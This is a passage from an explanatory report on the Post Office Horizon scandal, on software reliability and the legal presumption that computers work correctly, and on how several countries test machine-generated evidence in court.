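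By then the appellants had seen advice that a barrister, Simon Clarke, gave the Post Office in July 2013. Clarke wrote that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to mention them in his evidence, and that the Post Office had therefore breached its duties to defendants. The Post Office did not disclose the advice to the people it had convicted until 2020.

Appeals were slow, and many former sub-postmasters did not want to go back to court. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on the day it became law. It covers theft, false accounting and similar offences connected with branches that used Horizon, but excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. Nobody had to show that a bug had affected their branch. Ministers accepted that this would probably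 clear some guilty people, which they thought better than leaving hundreds of innocent people convicted. Scotland passed its own law.

### The inquiry's figures

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry and published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covers compensation and the effect on people's lives, partly through 17 first-hand accounts (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). It reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and that at least 59 others had contemplated suicide.

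STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates the Post Office's own prosecutions between 2000 and 2014 at 736. The larger figure includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

Williams was satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Legacy Horizon could produce errors. He said the organisation had nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was accurate. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* adds that some employees also knew of bugs in Horizon Online.

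The inquiry has not yet published its account of how the prosecutions came about. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said on 8 July 2026 that the remaining five volumes would appear together and were "some months away". The Metropolitan Police is investigating possible offences, including perjury. NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* lists press reports from 30 November 2026 that detectives are focusing on 15 suspects.

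### How much to blame on the presumption

Misra's case would probably have ended the same way if Parliament had kept section 69, the old requirement to prove that a computer had worked properly. Her expert had raised the possibility of faults, so the prosecution could no longer rely on the presumption and had to prove that Horizon was reliable. Jenkins's evidence persuaded the jury that it was, and would surely have satisfied section 69 too.

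A written certificate might not have helped either. Andy Dunks, a Fujitsu employee, gave a statement in *Bates* that at all material times the system was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the information in it. The wording closely follows section 69, which Parliament had repealed almost twenty years earlier. Under cross-examination, Dunks accepted that it was standard company text. If Fujitsu staff signed such statements when no law required them, they would probably have signed them under section 69 too.

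The presumption may have mattered more in cases that never reached a jury. Josephine Hamilton, the named appellant in the 2021 appeal, was charged with stealing about £36,000 from her branch in Hampshire, although a Post Office investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting. In return, the Post Office dropped the theft charge on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. No court ever tested the figures. If the Post Office had needed real evidence that Horizon was working before it could use its figures, it would have had to ask Fujitsu for audit data and fault records early on. Some cases would probably have collapsed then, and others might have seemed too expensive to bring.

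It is hard to know how many defendants pleaded guilty because of the presumption. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty weighs the likely sentence and the lawyer's advice as well as the rules of evidence. Many also believed they were the only ones having trouble, because the helpline told them so. Disclosing the Known Error Log would have corrected that belief, but a fairer rule of evidence would not have.

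Most lawyers who have written about the scandal treat the failure to disclose evidence as the main cause of the convictions, and so did the Court of Appeal. The UK Ministry of Justice similarly says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. The Ismay report is good evidence for that view. The Post Office's managers understood that an honest investigation would produce documents they would have to hand over, and they chose not to hold one. The law required investigators to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that pointed away from guilt, but nobody outside the Post Office checked whether they had.

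The Post Office's role as a private prosecutor made this worse. It claimed to be the victim of each theft, its staff investigated, its lawyers decided whether to charge, and it hoped to recover the money. An independent prosecutor might have examined the evidence more closely, but public prosecutors also obtained convictions on Horizon evidence in Scotland, where the Post Office could not bring its own prosecutions. They relied on what the Post Office told them, so separating the prosecutor from the operator helps little if the operator still controls the information.

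The effects of the presumption and the withheld records are harder to separate than the ministry suggests. Under the presumption, a defendant without documents loses the argument about whether the computer worked. If the prosecution had to prove that it worked, gaps in the records would count against the prosecution, and hiding a fault log would be less useful. A dishonest or badly informed witness could still testify that the system was reliable, as *Misra* showed. On the evidence so far, withheld records and misleading testimony did the most damage, and the presumption made both more effective.

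### Capture

Older convictions offer a partial check on this, because courts reached them while section 69 was still in force. The CCRC's *Owen, Patricia* describes Capture, accounting software that the Post Office introduced in June 1992 to replace handwritten accounts in smaller branches. Capture ran on a computer in the branch, which fits the kind of system the Post Office had in mind in October 1995 when it complained that section 69 could defeat its prosecutions.

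A month after that complaint, a routine check found an overclaim in the accounts of Patricia Owen, who ran a branch near Canterbury. She denied theft, but a jury convicted her in June 1998. Section 69 did not prevent her conviction, and it may have had little effect in cases like hers, because prosecutors could also rely on the accounts as the sub-postmaster's own statement of what the branch held.

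Owen, unlike Misra, had an expert report identifying specific faults. Her solicitors had commissioned it from a computing consultancy in 1997, and the CCRC says it found several faults that users would not necessarily notice. The jury does not seem to have heard it. The report resurfaced only after her death, when Sky News obtained a copy. Kroll, a consultancy the government hired to investigate Capture, has since found a reasonable likelihood that the software could create shortfalls.

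The CCRC referred Owen's case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. Early in 2026 it referred the case of Steve Marston, who was convicted in 1998 of theft and false accounting and had long believed he must have made a mistake himself. It has also referred the case of Gareth Snow, whose false accounting conviction depended on a different Post Office system, which handled automatic payments.

Flinders, who covers the scandal for Computer Weekly, reports that the Post Office is opposing all three appeals. Hodges (2026) called this opposition "inappropriate and harmful" in *Post Office Objections to Appeals Against Convictions*, a letter to the company on behalf of the government's compensation advisory board. Flinders also reports that the CCRC's interim chief executive saw a case for considering whether to extend the 2024 Act to people who had used Capture.

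At a hearing in 2026, the Court of Appeal set a timetable that ran to October. Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing* reports that Lord Justice Edis thought a full hearing was unlikely before 2027 because the three judges had other cases. As of 1 December, NewsNow listed a report of a third Capture referral in November 2026 but no judgment on any of these appeals.

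## How can a computer be reliable overall and still be wrong in the case at hand?

A computer system can get nearly everything right and still be the likely cause of an error in a disputed figure. Large programs contain faults that cause errors only in rare conditions, and disputes arise from the rare occasions when something went wrong. This is true even of well-made software, so the presumption that computers work correctly would be open to question even if Horizon had been a good system.

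### Faults that stay hidden

Software engineers call a mistake in a program a fault, and an occasion when the program does the wrong thing a failure. A fault stays in the program until somebody removes it, but it causes a failure only under particular inputs and conditions. Software does not wear out like a mechanical part. Someone who tests a terminal the day after it printed a wrong total may well find it working correctly, because the conditions that triggered the failure have passed.

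*The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) disputes the Commission's belief that most computer errors are either obvious or the result of wrong data. One counterexample is Intel's Pentium processor, which had a design fault that made some of its arithmetic slightly wrong. Many people used the chip, but apparently nobody outside Intel noticed the fault until a mathematics professor compared a new Pentium machine's results with those from his other computers.

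The fault in Toyota's software was harder to find. Drivers of certain models reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, and a team of NASA specialists spent several person-years looking for a software cause without success. Michael Barr, an engineer working as an expert witness, then found a fault that could have caused the acceleration. He said this took him about three person-years. Toyota disputes that the fault caused the reported incidents.

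The closest parallel to Horizon is a Welsh case, *R v Cahill; R v Pugh*. Prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records in 2012 because the records did not match the hospital's computer data. The trial collapsed three years later, when a technician from the system's manufacturer admitted that unnoticed data corruption on the central system had caused the mismatch.

These cases show that serious errors can stay hidden from users and experts, but not how often that happens. Ladkin and colleagues also think that errors in computer evidence come from software at least as often as from wrong data, but a handful of well-known examples cannot establish that proportion. The group has better evidence that faults are numerous and that many rarely show up.

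### How many faults, and how often they show

Programmers usually count faults per thousand lines of code. Watts Humphrey, whose figures Ladkin and colleagues cite, studied more than 8,000 programs by industrial developers and found an average of about 120 faults per thousand lines. Even the best 1% of developers made 11. Developers made these mistakes while writing the code, and testing removes many of them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly put the rate for commercial software at around 30 per thousand lines, and they describe 1 per thousand as world class for safety-critical software. A million-line program would contain 30,000 faults at the first rate and 1,000 at the second.

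Careful methods can produce far fewer faults. One company that used mathematical techniques to check its code reported about 1 fault per 25,000 lines, although one of the paper's authors founded that company. Fault counts also include every kind of flaw, many of them harmless, so they do not measure how often a program will fail.

Edward Adams of IBM measured that more directly in 1984. Using failure records from thousands of IBM computers, which together had run for tens of thousands of years, he estimated how often each known fault caused a failure. Faults in the most troublesome group did so about once in 30 months of running. But in each of nine software products, about a third of the faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

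Someone with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a given fault of that kind. An organisation running 10,000 machines continuously would encounter it about twice a year, and if its software contained a hundred such faults, it would have around 200 failures a year. Most of the people affected would be seeing the problem for the first time, and their colleagues elsewhere would truthfully say they had never seen it.

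Adams's figures are more than forty years old. Ladkin and colleagues accept that a company can now run its software on a large bank of cheap computers before release and find many of the faults Adams recorded. They argue that even rarer faults would remain. That seems likely, but they base this on their experience, not on a newer study like Adams's.

A rare failure is also hard to recognise, because a wrong total looks much like a right one. The barrister Paul Marshall told Computer Weekly that Seema Misra, the sub-postmaster convicted in 2010, could point only to the problem's effect, which was that her accounts did not balance. An ordinary user has none of the things that Christie says are needed to check a complex system's output: technical expertise, unrestricted access to the system and its data, and something independent to compare the output with.

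How much a hidden fault matters depends on the type of evidence. Ladkin and colleagues note that a software error could hardly produce a long, coherent chain of emails but could easily change a single calculated number in a spreadsheet. A branch shortfall is also a calculated number, so an error could easily change it too.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a company has 10,000 branches and each produces accounts every week. That makes 520,000 sets of weekly accounts, or "branch-weeks", a year. In 1 of every 100,000 branch-weeks, a software failure causes the system to report a shortfall when no money is missing. In 1 of every 50,000, somebody steals money and the system correctly reports the loss.

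In an average year, the software will produce 5.2 false shortfalls (520,000 ÷ 100,000) and theft will produce 10.4 real ones (520,000 ÷ 50,000). A third of the 15.6 shortfalls are therefore false, even though the software has worked properly in 99.999% of branch-weeks.

The chance that a reported shortfall is false depends on how often the software produces a false one compared with how often people steal. Software that is 99.999% reliable doesn't make a reported shortfall 99.999% certain to be real, because the percentage describes all branch-weeks, nearly all of which have no shortfall.

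Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer. *Transparency, evidence and dispute resolution* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) applies it to disputes over computer evidence in the form of odds. The odds of guilt before the evidence are multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. In the example, the odds of theft in any one branch-week start at about 1 to 50,000. A reported shortfall is certain if there was a theft and has a 1 in 100,000 chance if there was not, so it multiplies the odds by 100,000, making them 2 to 1 in favour of theft. The printout is very strong evidence, but theft was so unlikely to begin with that a third of reported shortfalls would still involve no theft.

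Changing how common theft is, with the software exactly as before, changes the answer a great deal:

| Branch-weeks with a theft | Thefts a year | False shortfalls a year | Share of shortfalls that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 104 | 5.2 | about 5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 10.4 | 5.2 | about 33% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.04 | 5.2 | about 83% |

So the more honest the staff are, the weaker a reported shortfall is as evidence of theft. The example leaves out innocent mistakes such as miscounting, which would further lower the share of shortfalls caused by theft. It also leaves out all other evidence. The odds of theft would rise sharply if the manager had paid an unexplained £3,000 into her bank account that week, and would probably fall if she had rung the helpline about the discrepancy before anyone else knew of it.

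In practice, nobody knows either rate, and an operator can easily misjudge both. If the company in the example treats every unexplained shortfall as theft, it will record about 16 thefts a year and no software failures. It can then cite those records as proof that its software never produces a false shortfall.

### The cases that reach court

Nearly all of the 520,000 branch-weeks in the example pass without anyone looking at them. Only the 15.6 with a shortfall can lead to an investigation, and some of those reach court. The cases a court sees are therefore not a fair sample of everything the computer did, which statisticians call a selection effect. Christie writes in Computer Weekly that criminal cases typically involve unusual or even freakish events, so the system's performance on an ordinary day is a poor guide to its performance in the case on trial.

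The Post Office's lawyers overlooked in the High Court that a computer can be reliable overall and still be wrong in a particular case. The Shape of Code, a software blog, quotes their opening argument that about 13,650 branches produced some 3 million sets of monthly accounts between 2000 and 2018. They compared this with a bug that had affected 16 branches. Sixteen in 3 million is about 1 in 190,000, which sounds negligible.

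That is roughly the chance that the bug affected a set of accounts picked at random. The claimants were not a random sample, because they had come forward with shortfalls they could not explain. Post Office Scandal's *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again* makes this objection to similar calculations by the Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden, and compares them to using the murder rate to judge whether a murder defendant is guilty.

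*Post Office Horizon System*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that any one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but nobody is surprised when ten people win out of 10 million. It is therefore better to work backwards and calculate how many bugs it would take to produce about 500 victims across the whole network. If each bug affected 16 branches, 31 would be enough. A program of only 31,000 lines would contain that many faults at McDermid and Kelly's world-class rate, though most would do less harm than the bug in question.

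None of this proves that the claimants were telling the truth. A thief would also blame the computer, so the cases selected for court include real thefts as well as false shortfalls. They exclude the uneventful weeks that made the system look so reliable.

Repeated shortfalls at one branch can mislead in a similar way. If software failures struck branches independently, two false shortfalls at the same branch in a year would be extremely unlikely, and a prosecutor could argue that only theft explains them. But a fault that depends on local conditions, such as an unreliable connection or an unusual way of closing the accounts, tends to recur at the same branch. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites. A failure rate averaged over 10,000 branches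 may therefore be far lower than the rate at the defendant's branch.

### What a clean test record shows

An operator might answer that it tested the system thoroughly and found no failures. A simple calculation shows how much that proves.

Suppose a tester runs n trials, and each has the same unknown chance p of failing. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the value of p at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

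(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who had begun to report operations with no complications, and advises using it when n is above 30.

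With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1% (0.99% without the approximation). The true failure rate might be far lower, but the tests alone cannot rule out one failure in a hundred. In the invented company, a 1% rate of false shortfalls would mean 5,200 a year.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, a run of 300 tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the failure rate is below 1%. Calculating that chance also requires a judgment about how likely different failure rates were before the tests began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet happened, recommends basing this judgment on all the available information, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when somebody uses it in later calculations. For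 an accounting program, the relevant information would include the fault history of earlier versions.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester enters the same sale 300 times, the 299 repeats add very little evidence, because a program that handles a sale correctly once will usually do so again. The trials must also resemble real use. Three hundred tests on a new terminal with a perfect connection give almost no evidence of what happens when the line drops halfway through a payment. And the program has to stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, so a tester would need fresh evidence after each change.

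To support a claim that a system fails at most once in 100,000 trials, a tester needs 300,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is one branch's accounts for one week, the invented company could collect that many in 30 weeks. It is harder to know that none of them contained a failure, because someone would have to check the system's figures against an independent record of what each branch really held. Without that check, a false shortfall looks like theft, so the tester does not count it as a failure.

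### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter requirements than these. Designers of civil airliners had to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

They calculate that an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing should put its chance of running another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more. For an even chance of a billion more, one would first need to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

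Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system under test, total running time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

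Other kinds of evidence raise confidence only modestly. If a company's development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Engineers can have separate teams write two versions of a program so that one catches the other's mistakes, but both teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, though the specification may be wrong about the world.

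Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the basic message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made far more testing possible, but as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment, and whatever decides which answers are correct, can be trusted. The numerical limit depends on the system and on what evidence anyone can collect about it, and they rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one limit applies to all software.

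A criminal case can require more reliable software than it first appears, although a prosecutor could fairly say that these arguments set too high a standard, since an accounting system doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner. For 95% of the shortfalls in the invented example to be thefts, the software could produce a false one in no more than about 1 branch-week in 950,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 2.85 million branch-weeks without a false shortfall. That is the company's entire network for five and a half years, with someone checking every account and no change to the software. For a disputed shortfall, examining that branch's detailed records would usually take far less work.

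### Devices that earn trust

Courts accept evidence from speedometers, traffic lights and breath testers, and it would be unreasonable to distrust every machine. Even critics of the presumption that computers work correctly accept this. Ladkin and colleagues say that such devices may justify the presumption. Mason would limit it to trusted classes of instrument, but questions whether it should still apply even to those, now that software controls most of them.

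Trust in devices such as breath testers and traffic lights is justified mostly because people can check them. A breath tester measures one thing, and officers can test it on air with a known alcohol content. A blood test can separately show whether the driver was over the limit. After earlier accidents, designers added mechanisms that stop traffic lights from showing green in two conflicting directions, and independent agencies inspect the lights. An accounting system, by contrast, performs thousands of different operations, and a correct answer on one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

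Simple designs also have fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing as little as possible from one trusted version to the next, so that the old version's record is still evidence about the new one. A speedometer whose design has barely changed in years has that kind of evidence behind it, while newly rewritten software does not.

Wide use justifies trust only if people notice and record failures. Thousands of branches used Horizon every day, but the Post Office treated shortfalls as the sub-postmasters' debts, so each additional year of use did little to test the software. A device used in a few hundred police stations may be much better tested if officers calibrate it regularly and someone collects the results.

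People can also have good reason to trust complex software. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year. Callers notice a dead line at once, and enough switches were in use to produce meaningful statistics. The record held only until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

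## How do other legal systems test evidence produced by machines?

In the United States and India, a party that offers a machine's output usually has to show something about the machine first. Australia and Canada have statutory presumptions, with limits that the English rule lacks. German authorities test speed cameras in advance, and courts then largely accept the readings. These countries also differ in what they let the opposing party see, which can matter more to a defendant than who has to produce evidence first.

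### What American courts require

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts and are similar to most states' rules, contain no general presumption that computers work. Rule 901(b)(9) instead lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the output is what the party says it is.

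In *United States v Gafford*, a 2025 appeal about stolen mail, the court required very little proof that a tracking device worked. A witness named Karen had posted an Apple AirTag to her brother as a test, and it arrived. She then posted one to her own home and traced it to Gafford's address. Gafford argued that she could not explain how the device worked, but the court accepted her test as sufficient. Daniel Capra (2026), a law professor who advises the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, comments in a memo to the committee that her test was enough only because the standard is so low. The decision still seems reasonable for an AirTag, which anyone can check by posting it somewhere.

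Rule 902(13), added in 2017, lets a party use a certificate instead of a witness. A qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result, and the other side must have notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

Judges sometimes reject these certificates. In *United States v Gogic*, a drug trafficking case that Capra also describes, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. Their certificate said that someone had copied the files from an "electronic storage medium". The prosecutors planned no further testimony and said they had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the messages. The judge held that the certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable, and refused to admit the spreadsheets without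 further evidence. Gogic had three experts ready to challenge the spreadsheets, which few defendants can afford.

Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is much stricter. The party calling an expert has to show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. If the expert relied on software, the judge considers the software too.

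A party can try to avoid this test by not calling an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness, so the match might only need to meet the lower standard of Rule 901.

### Proposed Rule 707

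The committee tried to close this gap with a new rule, Rule 707. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing the rule for comment. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* records the vote as eight to one, with the Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee, dissenting.

The published text covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a human witness. A court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The text exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

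The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers any computer printout. Others found the exemption for simple instruments vague, or worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert.

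They also disagreed about whether the problem existed. One submission to a January 2026 hearing argued that nobody would risk presenting something so technical without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department sent a letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". But federal public defenders told the committee that such evidence was already appearing in their cases. They distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that analyses the copy to infer who knows whom. Only the second does work that would otherwise need an expert. This seems a better dividing line than the word "machine", because it depends on what a jury is asked to believe.

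On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Members preferred a revised draft, but agreed unanimously to discuss it with technical experts and lawyers in the autumn before publishing anything. The revision covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The four requirements remain. The party offering the evidence must also give reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, although in "exceptional circumstances" a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft drops the exemption for simple instruments but exempts facts beyond reasonable dispute, such as a distance on Google Maps.

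The draft's explanatory note goes further than the rule on access. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the opponent and independent evaluators can use it, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown it to be reliable. That party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing a low error rate.

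Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

Neither version would clearly have covered Horizon. The published version applied only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and a calculated cash balance looks more like ordinary bookkeeping. The revised version would apply only if a court treated an accounting program as AI. In the shop manager's case, the printout would still need only to satisfy Rule 901(b)(9) or come with a certificate.

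The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, according to the summary of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). A police officer could not then simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, but courts could still use the existing exceptions to admit AI statements that merited it. The committee thinks the hearsay rule fits poorly, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would probably stop the crudest uses of AI, but it is harder to see how it fits disputes about a technical error rate.

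Utah adopted its own Rule 707, on "machine-generated evidence", without waiting for the federal committee. The rule took effect on 6 March 2026, after two-thirds of the members of each house had approved it (Utah Courts, *Rules of Evidence*, 2026). According to an AI-written summary on the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, it covers output presented alone or through a non-expert, and exempts simple measuring devices such as thermometers. So Utah's rule uses the wording that most commenters on the federal proposal considered too broad. By May, the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2026) had listed the rule as "going to Supreme Court for guidance".

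### Access to source code

A reliability test is of limited use to a defendant who cannot examine the system. In *State v Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors linked Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting partly through DNA from a gun and a ski mask. The samples contained DNA from several people, and conventional analysis could not resolve all of it. Cybergenetics ran the data through its program TrueAllele, which estimates how many times more likely the mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if the suspect did not.

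Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Cybergenetics regarded it as a trade secret and offered an inspection only on restrictive terms. It also said the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take a reviewer eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. Even at McDermid and Kelly's world-class fault rate, a program that long would contain about 170 faults.

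The state's intermediate appeal court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents, under a protective order to keep them confidential. Pickett had to show a particular need, and he did so with expert evidence about why the code mattered. The court would not accept the company's assurances and published validation studies as a substitute for an independent check.

Other American courts have disagreed. A Pennsylvania appeal court held in *Commonwealth v Foley* (2012) that scientists could validate TrueAllele without its source code, and a California court reversed an order to disclose the code in 2015. Their approach has some merit, because a laboratory can run the program on mixtures of known DNA and compare its results with the known answers, much as police check a breath tester. But such tests can miss a fault that appears only with unusual samples. In 2015, authorities in Queensland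 disclosed that a coding error in a rival program, STRmix, had affected 60 criminal cases. A defendant with a specific reason to doubt the software may therefore need the source code as well as validation studies.

### Presumptions in Australia and Canada

Australia's Evidence Act 1995 has two presumptions about machines. Section 146 applies where a court could reasonably find that a device is of a kind that, "if properly used, ordinarily produces" the claimed outcome. The court then presumes that the device produced that outcome on the occasion in question, unless someone offers evidence "sufficient to raise doubt". The Act gives a photocopier as an example. Section 146 resembles the narrower rule in *Cross on Evidence*, which the Law Commission did not adopt.

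Section 147 drops that condition for business records. If a business kept the document among its records and used the device for its work, the court presumes that the device produced the claimed outcome. The presumption does not cover documents produced for legal proceedings or in connection with a criminal investigation.

The shop's routine weekly statement would probably qualify for the presumption in section 147, while a special report that the company ran after calling the police would not. This exclusion removes the documents most likely to reflect a prosecutor's needs, but everyday accounting figures would still be protected. The manager would then have to raise doubt about the statement, a threshold about as low as the one the Law Commission intended for England.

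The Australian Act also lets a party make a reasonable request to examine or test a document or thing to settle questions about its authenticity or admissibility. If the other side refuses without good reason, the court can exclude the evidence. But a right to test a printout does not obviously extend to the whole system that produced it.

Canada's rule depends on who kept the record. Section 31.3 of the Canada Evidence Act sets out three ways to prove the integrity of an electronic records system, if there is no evidence to the contrary:

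- The party offers evidence that the computer was operating properly at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the record's integrity, and there is no other reasonable ground for doubt.
- The opposing party recorded or stored the document.
- Someone outside the case recorded or stored it in the ordinary course of business, and was not under the control of the party offering it.

The first closely resembles England's repealed section 69, but it requires only evidence capable of supporting a finding, not proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the others, a party does not have to prove the condition of a computer it did not run. Canada therefore assigns the burden according to who has access to the proof, whereas the English presumption applies regardless of who has it.

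As worded, though, section 31.3 could give someone like the shop manager less protection against a charge of theft than against a debt claim. If the company sued her, it would be a party relying on its own system and would need evidence that the computer had worked. In a public prosecution, the company is not a party, so the prosecution could try to use the third route even though the company is the alleged victim.

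Section 31.3 is also limited to helping a party satisfy the best evidence rule, which traditionally required the original document. It does not prove that the record's contents are true. Canadian prosecutors must disclose relevant material that they hold, but if only the company holds the error logs, the defence may have to apply to the court for them. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario is now drafting separate civil rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

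### India's certificates

India's evidence code, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, took effect in July 2024. Section 63 requires a party to include a certificate each time it submits an electronic record. The section's conditions come largely from England's old test for civil cases, section 5 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968. One condition is that the computer was operating properly during the relevant period, or that any fault did not affect the record.

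In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar* (2020), an election dispute, the Supreme Court of India held under the previous Act that a party offering a copy of an electronic record must have a certificate. A party who has the original device can instead produce it in court and testify about it. The court recognised that whoever controls a computer may refuse to sign a certificate, so a judge can order them to provide one, and can excuse a party who has done everything possible to obtain it.

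The 2023 Act added a second signature, from an expert, but the official form does not require the expert to confirm that the software calculates correctly. In Part A, the party states that the device was working properly, but only to the best of the signatory's knowledge and belief. In Part B, the expert identifies the source of the record and gives its hash value, a short code calculated from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

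A hash can show that nobody has altered a file since the hash was calculated. If an accounting system had already recorded a deposit twice, the hash would still match the wrong record. The certificate is therefore good evidence against later tampering but gives only a formal assurance about the software. It makes a named person responsible for a false statement, but Fujitsu's standard text about Horizon shows how easily such statements become routine. Section 63 itself gives the opponent no right to examine the system.

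### Germany's speed cameras

Germany does much of its testing of speed cameras before anyone is accused of speeding. Its national measurement institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, examines each type of camera, and calibration authorities check the individual devices. If the police follow the operating instructions, the courts treat the reading as the result of a "standardised measurement procedure". Since a 1993 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, judges have generally needed only to name the method and deduct a safety margin, often 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h. They investigate further if there are specific signs of an error.

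Courts told drivers to identify a specific error but refused them the raw measurement data that might contain one, because it was not in the case file. In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court held that such a refusal had violated a driver's right to a fair trial. Even if drivers cannot yet say what is wrong with the reading, they must in principle have access to relevant information that the authorities hold outside the file.

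The court left the simplified procedure in place. Drivers have to ask for the data in good time, and the data must relate to the accusation and be relevant to the defence. The judge has to investigate only if the driver finds a specific error. This seems a sensible compromise for many minor traffic cases. Most drivers never ask for the data, so courts save time on undisputed readings, and drivers who dispute a reading can still check it.

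Drivers can check a speed camera's reading against its raw measurements only if the camera stores them, and some cameras do not. In 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland ruled that courts there could not use readings from one such model after a driver challenged them. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up a similar complaint in 2023 because the driver had not adequately shown that the constitution required cameras to keep the data. Where courts accept readings without stored data, a manufacturer can avoid scrutiny by designing a device that keeps fewer records.

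Cameras are also easier to approve in advance than accounting systems, because a camera measures only one quantity. Testers of an accounting system would have far more to check and would have to repeat much of the work after each update.

### Whether stricter courts have ground to a halt

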